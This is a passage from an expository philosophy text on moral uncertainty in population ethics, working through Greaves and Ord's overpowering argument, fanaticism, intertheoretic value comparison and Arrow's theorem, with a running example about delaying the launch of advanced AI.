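The person-affecting theory counts only the sacrifice. The Total View also counts the future lives gained, so it favours the safer option by 6.93 × 10⁸ lives, which is 99 times the sacrifice. The safer option therefore has the higher expected value if the person's credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting theory.

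Greaves and Ord consider a million years conservative. Our species is about 200,000 years old, a typical mammal species lasts one to two million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for around a billion. Because the figure is an expected lifespan, a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years would be enough to justify it. But if humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, its expected future is only 10,000 years. The lower risk is then worth 7 × 10⁶ lives, which equals the loss from the sacrifice, so the two options are equally good on the Total View.

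Their estimate for space settlement leaves far more room for error. They supposed that people could settle one in a million of the galaxy's planets, or about 100,000, and that each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. Measured in years of the whole Earth's population living at today's quality, this comes to 100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = one billion. To begin settlement, present people would accept a 10% lower quality of life for 100 years, a loss of 10 on the same measure. The gain is about 100 million times the loss, so a credence in the Total View of slightly more than 1 in 100 million is enough.

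That calculation assumes the attempt succeeds. If the chance of success were one in a million, the ratio would drop to 99, the same as in the extinction estimate. If success were certain but there were only ten settlements, each lasting 1,000 years, the ratio would be 49 and the credence needed would be 2%.

The same calculation works for the one-year delay if a life-year is worth the same on both theories, a natural assumption when they disagree only about whose life-years count. Presentism favours launching now by 5.9 × 10¹⁰ life-years, and the Total View favours waiting by 6.94 × 10¹², about 118 times as much. If all credence is split between these two theories, waiting has the higher expected value when the credence in the Total View is above 1 ÷ 119, or roughly 0.84%.

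A shorter calculation gives the same threshold. Both theories count the 5.9 × 10¹⁰ life-years that existing people lose by waiting, so this loss enters the sum in full whatever the credences are. Only the Total View counts the 7 × 10¹² life-years that waiting secures for future people. Waiting is therefore better if the credence in the Total View times 7 × 10¹² is greater than 5.9 × 10¹⁰.

| How long the future lasts if humanity survives | Credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting |
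|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 84% |
| 100,000 years | 8.4% |
| 1 million years | 0.84% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00084% |

The threshold is inversely proportional to the length of the future. If the future lasts less than about 8,400 years, even the Total View favours launching now. Someone who thinks the Total View very unlikely can therefore favour launching now or not, depending on how long she expects the future to last. The thresholds are very different under an exchange rate that gives each theory equal stakes, and Greaves and Ord say that overpowering is then much harder to produce.

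### Views on which a larger future can be worse

A theory can keep the Total View from dominating in a large population only if it opposes the Total View by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", on which an outcome's value is the negative of total well-being, but nobody believes it. The plausible exception they discuss is the family of critical-level views, which includes the Total View as the case where the critical level, α, is 0.

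When someone has credence in several of these views, they act together as a single one. Suppose her credence is 40% in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α, and a unit of well-being is worth the same on both. For a population of n people with average well-being w, the two views contribute:

**0.4 × n × w + 0.1 × n × (w − α) = 0.5 × n × (w − α/5)**

This equals the contribution from 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. The effective critical level is the credence-weighted average of the separate levels, and in large populations the view with this average level outweighs the others.

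In the one-year delay case with future lives of 70 years, waiting is better if the effective level is below about 69.4. Someone who divides her credence equally between the Total View and a view with α at 100 has an effective level of 50, so waiting is better by 1.9 × 10¹² life-years. But if she has 93% credence in the Total View and 7% in a view with α at 1,000, her effective level is 70. Future lives of 70 years then add nothing to the sum, and launching now is better because existing people lose by waiting. A small credence in an extremely high critical level can therefore determine which option is better, just as a small credence in the Total View can.

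Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people's welfare would be above the effective critical level, though they accept that mediocre lives or a very high level would reverse the conclusion. Mogensen is more worried that it would fall below. He knows of no plausible theory that has a negative critical level and values each life independently of the others, so credence in critical-level views can only raise the effective level. He thinks most lives would fall below a level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, once animals are included.

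Digital minds make the problem worse. Mogensen describes a future imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work and many exist only for minutes or hours. If each copy counts as a separate life, one that lives contentedly for a day has a well-being of only 0.0027, like the digital workers in the earlier example. A person with 99.997% credence in the Total View and 0.003% in a view with α at 100 has an effective level of 0.003, which is higher than 0.0027, so an enormous population of such copies counts as a disaster for her even though she is almost certain that it is good.

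Credence in the Average View could offset credence in a positive critical level. When a very large number of lives are unaffected by a choice, the Average View ranks additions to the population almost as a critical-level view would, with the critical level at the average well-being of those unaffected lives. Mogensen notes that most creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals, whose lives may have been bad on average. If so, that critical level is negative. But with a fixed exchange rate, the Average View's stakes shrink as the population grows, so the offset would be small.

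A view that gives bad lives extra weight can also make a large future a reason for taking risks. Suppose that, of every ten future people, nine have lives at 70 and one has a life at −70. On the Total View, these ten lives add as much value as eight good ones. If a view counts negative well-being 100 times as heavily, the ten lives together are as bad as 91 good lives are good. Someone with just over 8% credence in this view and the rest in the Total View would then count the whole future as a loss. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to bad lives because it holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, although few of its defenders would choose a factor of 100.

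Greaves and Ord tested only person-affecting views that ignore both future happiness and future misery, but other such views count the misery. If 1% of future lives had a welfare of −70 and the rest had 70, counting only the miserable lives would give a loss proportional to the Total View's gain. The Total View's stakes would be 98 times as large at any population size, so it would not outweigh the other view for someone with 99.5% credence in the latter. Mogensen argues, however, that anyone who accepts this asymmetry between happy and miserable lives has good reason to reject the principle that would make extinction better.

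On some views of inequality, the stakes grow even faster with population size than they do on the Total View. One measure of inequality adds up the differences in well-being between every pair of people. In a population of n people, half at 10 and half at 12, those differences come to n²/2, while total well-being is 11n. Even if each unit of difference matters only a billionth as much as a unit of well-being, inequality outweighs total well-being once there are more than 22 billion people. Mogensen takes additive measures like this seriously, but he also discusses alternatives that divide by the population's size or count equality between two people as a good. Whether a large future is good can therefore depend on which measure of inequality someone has credence in. Greaves and Ord's list of theories leaves out this question.

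### The effective repugnant conclusion

People often reject the Total View to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but those who still give the view a little credence may end up with a similar conclusion. Greaves and Ord define the effective repugnant conclusion as the claim that, for any population of very well-off people, some population with lives barely worth living is higher in the combined ranking.

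In the earlier example, the larger population at 0.1 is better on the Total View than the ten billion people at 100 if it has more than ten trillion members. Suppose a person has 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, and treats one unit of average well-being as worth ten billion units of total well-being. The larger population then has the higher expected value if it has more than about a quadrillion members. Cutting her credence in the Total View from 100% to 1% has multiplied the necessary population by only about 100.

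Greaves and Ord first reply that, strictly speaking, the rule implies only a weaker conclusion, about lives barely above the effective critical level. They admit that this will reassure few people, because the effective level may be close to zero and a high level causes other problems.

Greaves and Ord's better reply is that the effective conclusion is more plausible than the original. On most rivals of the Total View, the smaller, happier population is better by a modest amount, while on the Total View a sufficiently large population of barely good lives is better by an enormous amount. A person can think the first verdict more likely and still see why the difference in stakes matters. But this reply appeals to stakes, which is what critics of the rule question. Greaves and Ord expect that many people will still find the conclusion repugnant, and they accept that this is evidence against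 applying the rule without exceptions.

### Pascal's mugging and insurance

The broader charge is fanaticism, a term *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) uses for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good, and otherwise nothing, is always better than a certain moderate good. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates this view with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Under moral uncertainty, the tiny chance can be one's credence in a moral theory.

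Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging shows why this seems wrong. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of value you name in return. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if your credence in his story is above zero, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord add a moral example in which someone may have a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good, but no amount of supposed goodness should make her do it.

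Greaves and Ord also point out that it is often reasonable to act on a low probability. People sensibly insure their homes although the chance of a claim is well below 1%. A revised rule should therefore deal with the mugger without making insurance irrational. Greaves and Ord think that their cases of extinction risk and space settlement are more like insurance than like the mugger's offer. They argue that, given the state of the debate, an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View and other critical-level views. Most people already believe that extinction would be very bad, so the rule's advice in these cases is not repugnant in the way that burning cats is.

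This comparison includes only one of the two probabilities involved. In the extinction estimate, the sacrifice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. With 1% credence in the Total View, the chance that the sacrifice prevents extinction and the Total View is true is 1 in 10 million. In the one-year delay case, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. These probabilities are much lower than the chance of a claim on home insurance, though the stakes are still based on estimates of the future rather than chosen by a stranger to win an argument.

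The effective repugnant conclusion is closer to the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord think this supports only a modest change to the rule, limited to extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes. They do not claim that everyone must accept overpowering in more ordinary cases, and they say it is not unreasonable to reject the rule because of those cases. Their result shows that excluding theories with infinite stakes won't be enough, since finite stakes can also produce overpowering with ordinary credences.

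Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. Wilkinson argues that if we reject it, how we rank our options must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probabilities or depend on irrelevant background uncertainty. For example, if each extra good life matters less the more good lives there have been, whether we should take a risk today may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is better than the alternatives.

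### Attempts to limit extreme stakes

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is not a special problem for moral uncertainty, because the best solution to it under factual uncertainty will probably work under moral uncertainty too. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) tests several such solutions and finds that moral uncertainty creates new difficulties for them.

The Total View puts no upper bound on value, since an extra happy person adds the same amount however many others exist. As long as a person has some credence in this view, a large enough future population will dominate the sum. Proposing a version with an upper bound doesn't solve this, because that version is a different theory and she can have credence in both.

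The bound could instead be part of the rule for combining theories. Baker considers two options. The first is worth 10 on a moderate theory and 5 on a fanatical one, and the second is worth 5 and 1,000,000. With credences of 0.99999 in the moderate theory and 0.00001 in the fanatical one, the credence-weighted sum is about 10 for the first option and 15 for the second. Baker then replaces each value x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which barely changes small values but never exceeds 100. The totals become about 9.97 and 5, so the option that is better on the moderate theory now ranks higher.

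But a bound also hides differences that should matter. Suppose one theory, with 49% credence, favours option A by 100,000, and another, with 51%, favours option B by 10,000. The bound reduces both figures to almost exactly 100, so option B ranks higher, even though the difference between the options is ten times larger under the first theory.

The answer also depends on the size of the bound. In the one-year delay case, if launching now counts as zero and a function of the same shape is applied to the advantage of waiting, a bound of 10¹² life-years raises the credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting from 0.84% to about 5.6%. A bound of 10¹¹ raises it to about 35%. A person may reasonably be unsure which bound is right, or whether to use one at all. Baker points out that averaging over this further uncertainty makes the fanatical theory dominate again, because the unbounded rule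 still gives vastly larger figures. He suggests that a defender might deny that any further rule applies at that level, but that position needs an argument.

Another approach is to give less weight to good outcomes that are unlikely, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion allows. One simple version squares their probabilities, so that 1% counts as 0.01%. Overpowering still happens, but at that probability it takes a future 100 times as large.

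Risk aversion may also have less effect than it first appears. Mogensen compares a certain gain of 2 units of well-being with an even chance of gaining 1 or 4. When probabilities are squared to represent risk aversion, the certain gain scores 2 and the gamble 1.75. But suppose there is an unknown background amount of well-being, with a 20% chance of 0, a 60% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 10. The certain gain now scores 5.4 and the gamble 5.57, so the risk-averse person takes the gamble. Someone uncertain about how much well-being exists elsewhere in the universe may therefore choose almost as if she were risk-neutral.

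Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities would justify refusing Pascal's mugger, but it can also recommend terrible gambles. In Baker's example, a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom counts as equal to a guaranteed penny if the chance of doom is below the cut-off. The rule must also specify which probability to compare with the cut-off. Waiting a year raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%, and neither figure is small. The chance that waiting makes the difference is only 1 in 1,000, and multiplying it by a low credence in the Total View makes it smaller still. A rule with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 could therefore count the future in full or ignore it, depending on which of these probabilities it uses.

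Some philosophers think we can disregard possibilities we know to be false, even if we give them some credence. That may work for the mugger's secret powers, but Baker doubts that it works for moral theories, because nobody knows that the theories on which the far future matters most are false.

He raises the same doubt about amplified theories, which give the same verdict as a familiar theory on every choice but on which everything matters many times more. Greaves and Ord recommend very low credence in "hysterical" theories of this kind. Baker replies that the usual ways of comparing moral theories don't distinguish an amplified theory from the original, since both give the same verdicts for the same reasons.

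Amplification could also work against the Total View. Suppose a version of presentism counts every life-year 10,000 times as much as the ordinary version does. It would favour launching now by 5.9 × 10¹⁴, so 1.2% credence in it would outweigh 98.8% credence in the ordinary Total View. Low credence in such theories preserves the original result only if the credence falls faster than the amplification rises.

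In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose changing how the theories' values are averaged. They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options someone starts with, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that then dictate the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

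Their most resistant alternative chooses the option with the highest median value, weighted by credence. It is not k-fanatical for any k below 50%. In the one-year delay case, the Total View would need more than 50% credence to prevail over presentism, even if the future contained a trillion times as many people. But the rule fails to give the desired verdict in the case of Susan and her two dying patients. If she were 51% confident that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing, the rule would require her to give Anne the whole dose and let Charlotte die, to gain one unit of well-being for Anne.

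Szabo and colleagues suggest a compromise that removes theories from the top and bottom of each option's range, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and then averages the rest. In the delay case, 10% trimming would exclude the Total View if it had 10% credence, because it gives both options the higher value, and launching now would win. At 11% credence, the Total View would count in full, and waiting would win by about 7 × 10¹¹ life-years. The amount of trimming would determine the credence above which the Total View counts, and they leave open how much trimming is right.

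## Whether the theories' scales can be compared

The 0.84% threshold in the one-year delay case depends on the assumption that a life-year is worth the same on presentism as on the Total View. Some critics argue that nothing could make this assumption true or false. If they are right, the threshold is meaningless, and so is every other calculation that combines credences and values across theories.

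### What a ranking of gambles leaves open

Many axiologies rank gambles as well as outcomes, and a ranking of gambles shows the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose that, on some theory, a middling outcome is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The middling outcome is then 70% of the way from worst to best. Values of 0, 0.7 and 1 for the worst, middling and best outcomes fit this ranking, but so do 0, 70 and 100, or 20, 90 and 120. Hedden explains in *Does MITE Make Right?* that a ranking that obeys the standard axioms of decision theory fixes a value function V only up to the form aV + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

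Adding b to a theory's values doesn't affect how the options rank. A person's credence in the theory is the same whichever option she chooses, so b changes every option's total by the same amount. Multiplying the values by a can change the ranking, because it scales the differences between options on that theory.

Greaves and Ord illustrate this with a choice between two populations, one of 4 people at 50 and one of 16 people at 25. The larger population has the higher total, 400 compared with 200, and the smaller has the higher average. With equal credence in the Total View and the Average View, the case for the larger population is:

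**0.5 × (400 − 200) + 0.5 × (25 − 50) = 100 − 12.5 = +87.5**

Multiplying the Average View's values by a million makes the averages 50 million and 25 million. This doesn't change how any outcomes or gambles rank on the Average View, but the sum is now about −12.5 million, so the smaller population comes out better. Any multiplier above 8 is enough to make the smaller population come out better.

The delay case is just as sensitive. The table shows the minimum credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting, if the rest is in presentism.

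| Value of one presentist life-year, in life-years on the Total View | Credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0085% |
| 1 | 0.84% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% |

Both theories rank every option in the same way in all four rows.

### Gracely, Hudson and Broome

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) quotes three philosophers who doubt that any row of such a table could be the right one. In 1996, Edward Gracely compared total utilitarianism with a person-affecting version. He asked whether a small loss on the person-affecting theory matters more or less than a large loss, including lives never created, on the total theory. He could not see how anyone would answer this because, he wrote, there is "no abstract scale of 'wrongness' outside of the rank provided within a theory".

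The delay case raises the same question, because the stakes look about 118 times as large on the Total View as on presentism only if we assume that both theories use the same unit. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, uses nearly the same pair of theories as his example and argues that the comparison comes from the uncertain person's ideal deliberation.

James Hudson argued in 1989 that someone unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only thing of value cannot believe in a common measure for the two, because she is certain that one of them is worthless. That certainty does not rule out a comparison. A person with two tickets in a lottery that has one winner knows that at least one of her tickets is worthless, yet she can still compare what each would pay if it won, because both prizes are in money. Hudson's agent lacks such a common unit, and her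 certainty that one of the values is worthless adds nothing to Gracely's objection.

John Broome objected in 2012 that the Total View measures value in units of well-being and the Average View in units of well-being per person, so averaging the two would be like averaging a distance and a speed. He thinks most theories of value are incomparable in this way. But a difference in units means only that the sum needs a conversion factor. Multiplying a speed by a journey time gives a distance, and multiplying average well-being by a fixed number of people gives an amount of well-being. However, the Average View provides no basis for choosing that number. Broome's objection also doesn't apply to Gracely's pair, presentism and the Total View, since both add up well-being.

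### Meaningless, inconsistent or underdetermined

Someone who calls the sum incoherent could be making any of three charges, and they need different replies.

One objection is that the sum is meaningless. If yesterday was 20°C and today is 10°C, yesterday was "twice as warm" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 68 and 50. The ratio reflects the choice of scale rather than the weather. "Waiting has the higher expected value" is meaningless in the same way if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of units. To answer this objection, a defender has to explain what it would mean for a unit of value on one theory to equal a given number of units on another.

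Another charge is that the sum is inconsistent, so that following it could lead someone in a circle. This can't happen if the exchange rate stays fixed, because each option then has a single number and numbers have a consistent order. It can happen if the rate changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose someone has equal credence in the Total View and presentism, and three options have these values:

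| Option | Total View | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 6 | 0 |

If she counts the units equally when comparing X and Y, X wins. If she then counts each presentist unit ten times as much when comparing Y and Z, Y wins. But Z beats X whatever the exchange rate, so every option loses to one of the others. Some rules let the rate vary with the available options, despite the drawback that this can produce such results.

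The remaining objection is that the sum is underdetermined, because many exchange rates each give a consistent ranking and the theories don't determine which one is right. This objection is milder than the others but harder to answer, and the table for the delay case shows how much can depend on the choice of rate.

Sometimes a decision requires only a rough exchange rate between the theories' units. Susan, who had to divide a drug between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte, was unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts. Splitting the dose has the highest expected value if a unit on the theory that counts Charlotte is worth between 1/48 and 24.5 units on the theory that does not. The upper limit is nearly 1,200 times the lower one, so Susan needs only a very rough estimate of the rate. In the delay case, a person with 10% credence in the Total View should favour waiting if a presentist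 life-year is worth less than about 13 life-years on the Total View. That person needs a more precise estimate than Susan does, but not an exact one.

### Riedener's representation theorem

Riedener replies to the charges of meaninglessness and inconsistency with a representation theorem, which is a proof that any ranking that meets certain conditions orders options in the same way as some sum. His conditions apply to each theory's ranking of gambles and also to the combined ranking, which orders options by how good they are in light of a person's uncertainty about both facts and axiologies. Both kinds of ranking must satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

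- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Completeness:** of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble that might yield A is better than an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

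The combined ranking must also respect unanimity among the theories in which the person has some credence. If two options are equally good on all of these theories, they are equally good overall. If one option is at least as good as another on all of them, and better on at least one, it is better overall.

If a combined ranking meets these conditions, we can choose a value function to represent each theory's own ranking so that the credence-weighted sum of these functions ranks the options the same way as the combined ranking.

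For someone whose credences stay fixed, the reason is fairly simple. Each option has a list of expected values, one for each theory. Unanimity implies that two options with the same list are equally good overall, so an option's overall score depends only on its list. If a coin toss decides between two options, the value of the toss on each theory is halfway between the values of the two options, and by the axioms its overall score is halfway between their scores. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The overall score must therefore be the sum of the theories' values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, perhaps plus a constant. The weights must be positive, because an option that is better on one theory and no worse on the others must have a higher score.

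The economist John Harsanyi used a similar argument in 1955 to defend adding up people's welfare. Unanimity is more controversial for people than for theories. Suppose two people can either each have a welfare of 20 for certain or enter a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each expects 20.5 from the lottery, so both have better prospects with it. An egalitarian can still object that the lottery is certain to leave them unequal. Riedener finds no comparable objection for theories, and it is hard to think of one, since a theory has no claim to a fair share.

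Independence is easier to doubt. Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories. On one theory, option A is worth 0 and option B 30, while on the other A is worth 31 and B 0. To be cautious, she takes the square root of each theory's expected value before weighting it by her credence, so that low values count for more. A then scores about 2.8 and B about 2.7, but a coin toss between them scores 3.9. By her rule, she should therefore toss a coin rather than choose either option. Independence rules this out, because it implies that a coin toss between two options is never better than both. But some people will think the coin toss a sensible hedge, and Riedener accepts that such cases can also count against the axiom.

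The theorem shows that a sum with a fixed exchange rate is consistent. Riedener gives the exchange rate a meaning by defining a difference in value on one theory as three times as great as a difference on another if it counts three times as much in the combined ranking when the theories are equally probable. Andrew Sepielli has objected that this kind of definition assumes the rule it is meant to support. Riedener replies that most of the support for the rule comes from the conditions, which lead to a weighted sum. The definition adds only that if a theory counts for more than its probability explains, the extra weight is due to a difference in scale.

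### Separating credence from scale

Each weight in the sum is a product:

**weight of a theory = credence in the theory × size of its unit**

A person's choices reveal at most the weights' relative sizes. Suppose Ann has 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in presentism, and counts their units equally. Ben has 50% credence in each, but counts a presentist unit as worth 99 units on the Total View. In both cases presentism has 99 times the weight of the Total View, so Ann and Ben will always make the same choices, including in the delay case, and an observer could not tell from those choices which of them thinks the Total View unlikely.

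Riedener separates credence from scale by asking for judgments under hypothetical credences as well as actual ones. In one example, someone is unsure whether only human welfare matters or only the welfare of other animals. She judges that if these theories had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, inflicting a given pain on a human would be exactly as bad as inflicting it on an animal. A unit on the human theory must then be worth two units on the animal theory, because the human theory is half as probable in this case. She also judges that, given her actual credences, inflicting a pain on a human is as bad as inflicting twice as much pain on an animal, so her actual credence in each theory must be 1/2.

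This method works only if she can make such judgements and they fit together. She can never test the first judgement in practice, because no choice between hurting a human and hurting an animal changes how probable the theories are. Riedener also accepts that his definition doesn't settle which judgements are correct, or what makes them correct.

Hedden argues that no principled comparison is possible unless we start with many judgements about what morally uncertain people ought to do. The sum can then at best extend those judgements to new cases. This role is modest but useful, because a single judgement can fix the rate between two theories. Suppose someone thinks that, with equal credence in presentism and the Total View, saving one existing person and creating five people with equally good lives ahead of them would be equally good. Saving the person has value on both theories, but creating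 the five has value only on the Total View, so a presentist unit must be worth four units on the Total View. Favouring waiting a year then requires a credence of 3.3% in the Total View. If she had said two people instead of five, the units would be equal and the threshold would again be 0.84%.

Few people have a precise answer to a question like this, and it is unclear what would show that one answer is better than another. Riedener thinks it can be most reasonable to treat some theories as only roughly comparable, which means giving up Completeness for the combined ranking. One way to do this is to accept a range of exchange rates and rank one option above another only if it does better at every rate in the range. If the range ran from 1 to 100 Total View life-years per presentist life-year, someone with more than 46% credence in the Total View would rank waiting above launching now, someone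 with less than 0.84% would rank launching now above waiting, and someone in between would rank neither above the other.

### Arrow's theorem without comparable scales

A sceptic might prefer a rule that uses no exchange rate at all. Results from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one ranking, show how little such a rule can do. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, sets out the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951. With theories in place of people, they are:

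- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a complete and transitive ranking whatever the theories imply about the options.
- **Unanimity:** if one option is better than another on every theory, it is better overall.
- **Independence of other options:** the ranking of two options depends only on how the theories evaluate those two.
- **No dictator:** no theory always gets its way regardless of the others.

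Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options and the rule can use only each person's ordering of them. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended the result to rules that may also use the sizes of the gaps between options, as long as different people's scales can't be compared.

The example of the two populations shows why the extra information doesn't help. The Total View assigns the smaller and larger populations values of 200 and 400, and the Average View assigns them 50 and 25. If each scale is arbitrary, we can rewrite the first pair as 0 and 1, and the second as 1 and 0. We can do the same for any other two options on which these theories disagree, however much is at stake. A rule that is unaffected by arbitrary rescaling and considers only two options at a time must therefore treat all these disagreements alike. It can use only each theory's ranking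 of the options, so Arrow's original theorem applies.

One obvious rule of this kind is a vote in which each theory gets votes in proportion to the person's credence in it. Suppose the first 100 people ever to live can bring about one of three futures.

| Future | Existing people | Newcomers | Total View | Average View | Presentism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 at 12 | None | 1,200 | 12 | 1,200 |
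| Happy | 100 at 10 | 100 at 16 | 2,600 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Large | 100 at 11 | 1,000 at 5 | 6,100 | 5.5 | 1,100 |

With credences of 40% in the Total View, 35% in the Average View and 25% in presentism, Large beats Happy by 65% to 35%, Happy beats Small by 75% to 25%, and Small beats Large by 60% to 40%. These results form a cycle, so the vote gives no ranking.

With two theories, one becomes a dictator as follows. Suppose X is better than Y on the Total View, Y is better than X on the Average View, and the rule ranks X above Y. Take a third option, Z, that is worse than Y on both theories. By unanimity the rule ranks Y above Z, so it must also rank X above Z. This argument assumes nothing about how X compares with Z on the Average View, so the rule follows the Total View on X and Z even if Z is better on the Average View. Similar steps extend this to every pair of options. If the rule had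 instead ranked X and Y as equal, the same reasoning would have made both theories dictators, which is impossible.

A dictator among theories is less objectionable than a dictator among people, because it can be the theory the decision-maker thinks most likely. But the decision-maker's credence in that theory might be only 34%, and it would prevail even when almost nothing was at stake according to it and a great deal was at stake according to the others.

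The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. In the delay case, which has two, voting by credence meets all four conditions provided no theory has more than half the credence. If a third option is added, such as waiting ten years, the theorem applies.

### Whether a fixed list of theories escapes the theorem

Requiring an unrestricted domain makes sense for voters, who could have had different preferences, but it is strange for moral theories. The Total View could not have given four people at 50 any value other than 200, up to a change of scale, so there seems to be no reason to ask how a rule would rank the options if the theory had. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a similar doubt in 1985, on the grounds that the way a value ranks given options can't change.

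Nebel offers two replies in defense of the usual framework, which concerns people's well-being. The first is that how good a possible world is for someone may depend on what she values. The second is that, even if it doesn't, we may not know how good that world is for her. Neither reply applies well to population axiologies. Their value functions don't depend on anyone's tastes in this way, and someone unsure of a detail, such as the level of α, can divide her credence among several theories, each with its own fixed values.

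Even without the condition, a single fixed list of theories can cause the same problem if the options are varied enough to supply every pattern of values that the proof needs. Presentism and the Total View allow such variety. For any two numbers, we can describe an outcome in which existing people's well-being adds up to the first and everyone's adds up to the second, since the well-being of additional people can make up the difference. The Total View and the Average View are more tightly linked, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people and so always has the same sign. But in gambles, the expected total and the expected average can have opposite signs. In an otherwise empty world, an even chance of one person at −10 or a thousand people at 1 each has an expected total of 495 and an expected average of −4.5.

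A better reply to the theorem is to question the requirement that rescaling one theory's values should never affect the ranking. If the theories and their values are fixed, this requirement makes the rule treat different choices alike, not just different ways of writing down the same facts. Suppose that waiting is better on the Total View by seven trillion life-years in one choice and by a single life-year in another, while the loss on presentism is the same in both. The rule would have to give the same verdict in both cases, even though there is a real difference between them on the Total View alone, without any comparison with presentism.

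Nebel makes a similar complaint about social choice theory, whose standard conditions treat a real doubling of everyone's well-being in the same way as a halving of the unit that measures it. He describes a rule that never compares one person's well-being with another's but still violates the requirement that rescaling leave the ranking unchanged. The rule sets a special level for each person and ranks outcomes by how many people are above their own level. It breaks ties by giving priority to one person's interests, then a second person's, and so on. It has no dictator and uses only the order of outcomes for each person. The special levels are arbitrary, and Nebel allows that there may be good reasons to reject rules that rely on them. But his example shows that refusing to compare scales does not by itself imply the requirement.

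A fixed exchange rate could have the same status as Nebel's special levels. It would be a basic fact about how to weigh theories under uncertainty, and no theory would have to contain it. This is also why Riedener's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's. Riedener's weights apply to particular value functions, so anyone who doubles the Total View's values must halve its weight, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But an arbitrary number is a much more serious problem in a calculation used to decide whether to launch advanced AI than in a rule that Nebel describes only as a counterexample.

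Someone who wants to keep unanimity can do so in other ways. She can accept a dictator and follow the theory she finds most plausible, as Gracely recommended. She can let the ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. Or she can give up a complete ranking and call one option better only when it is at least as good on every theory and better on some. She then reaches no verdict on the one-year delay if she has any credence in both presentism and the Total View.

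The last of these is hard to accept as a general policy. In Susan's case, if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, treating Anne is 1 unit better than splitting the dose, so the theories aren't unanimous and the policy can't recommend splitting. Anyone who thinks Susan should split the dose has already accepted a rough comparison between the two theories.

Comparisons of value between theories are harder to justify than comparisons of welfare between people. Hedden points out that if two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we have good reason to think they suffer about equally. Theories have no bodies or behaviour to compare, so evidence for an exchange rate between their scales would have to come from what the theories imply or from judgements about how to act when unsure between them.

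## Setting the exchange rate by what the theories share

Two theories can overlap enough to suggest an exchange rate, even though neither value function contains one. The content-based method starts from a change that is good for the same reason on both theories, such as an extra year of life for someone alive today, and gives that change the same value on both. Each theory's own ratios then determine the value of everything else.

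Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, illustrates the method with Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in hedonism, on which only pleasure counts, and 1 − p in a broader theory on which both count. A hedon is some fixed amount of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the broader theory. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so hedons enter her sum in full, while aesthetons count only if the broader theory is true:

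**EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)**

With 30% credence in the broader theory, she should give up 10 hedons for 40 aesthetons, since 0.3 × 40 is 12.

Presentism and the Total View seem to fit the same formula, with the well-being of existing people replacing hedons and the well-being of future people replacing aesthetons. MacAskill and colleagues find the comparison intuitively obvious, because the theories differ only about whose well-being matters. A presentist who comes to accept the Total View can add more people to those who count without concluding that she used to care too much or too little about her neighbours.

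### How wrong the natural rate would have to be

This method assumes that a life-year for an existing person has the same value under both theories. The 0.84% threshold in the one-year delay case rests on this assumption, which makes the stakes under the Total View about 118 times those under presentism. The table shows how much more a life-year for an existing person would have to be worth under presentism than under the Total View for launching now to be the better choice.

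| Credence in the Total View (the rest in presentism) | How many times as much it must count on presentism |
|---|---|
| 50% | 118 |
| 25% | 39 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 1.2 |

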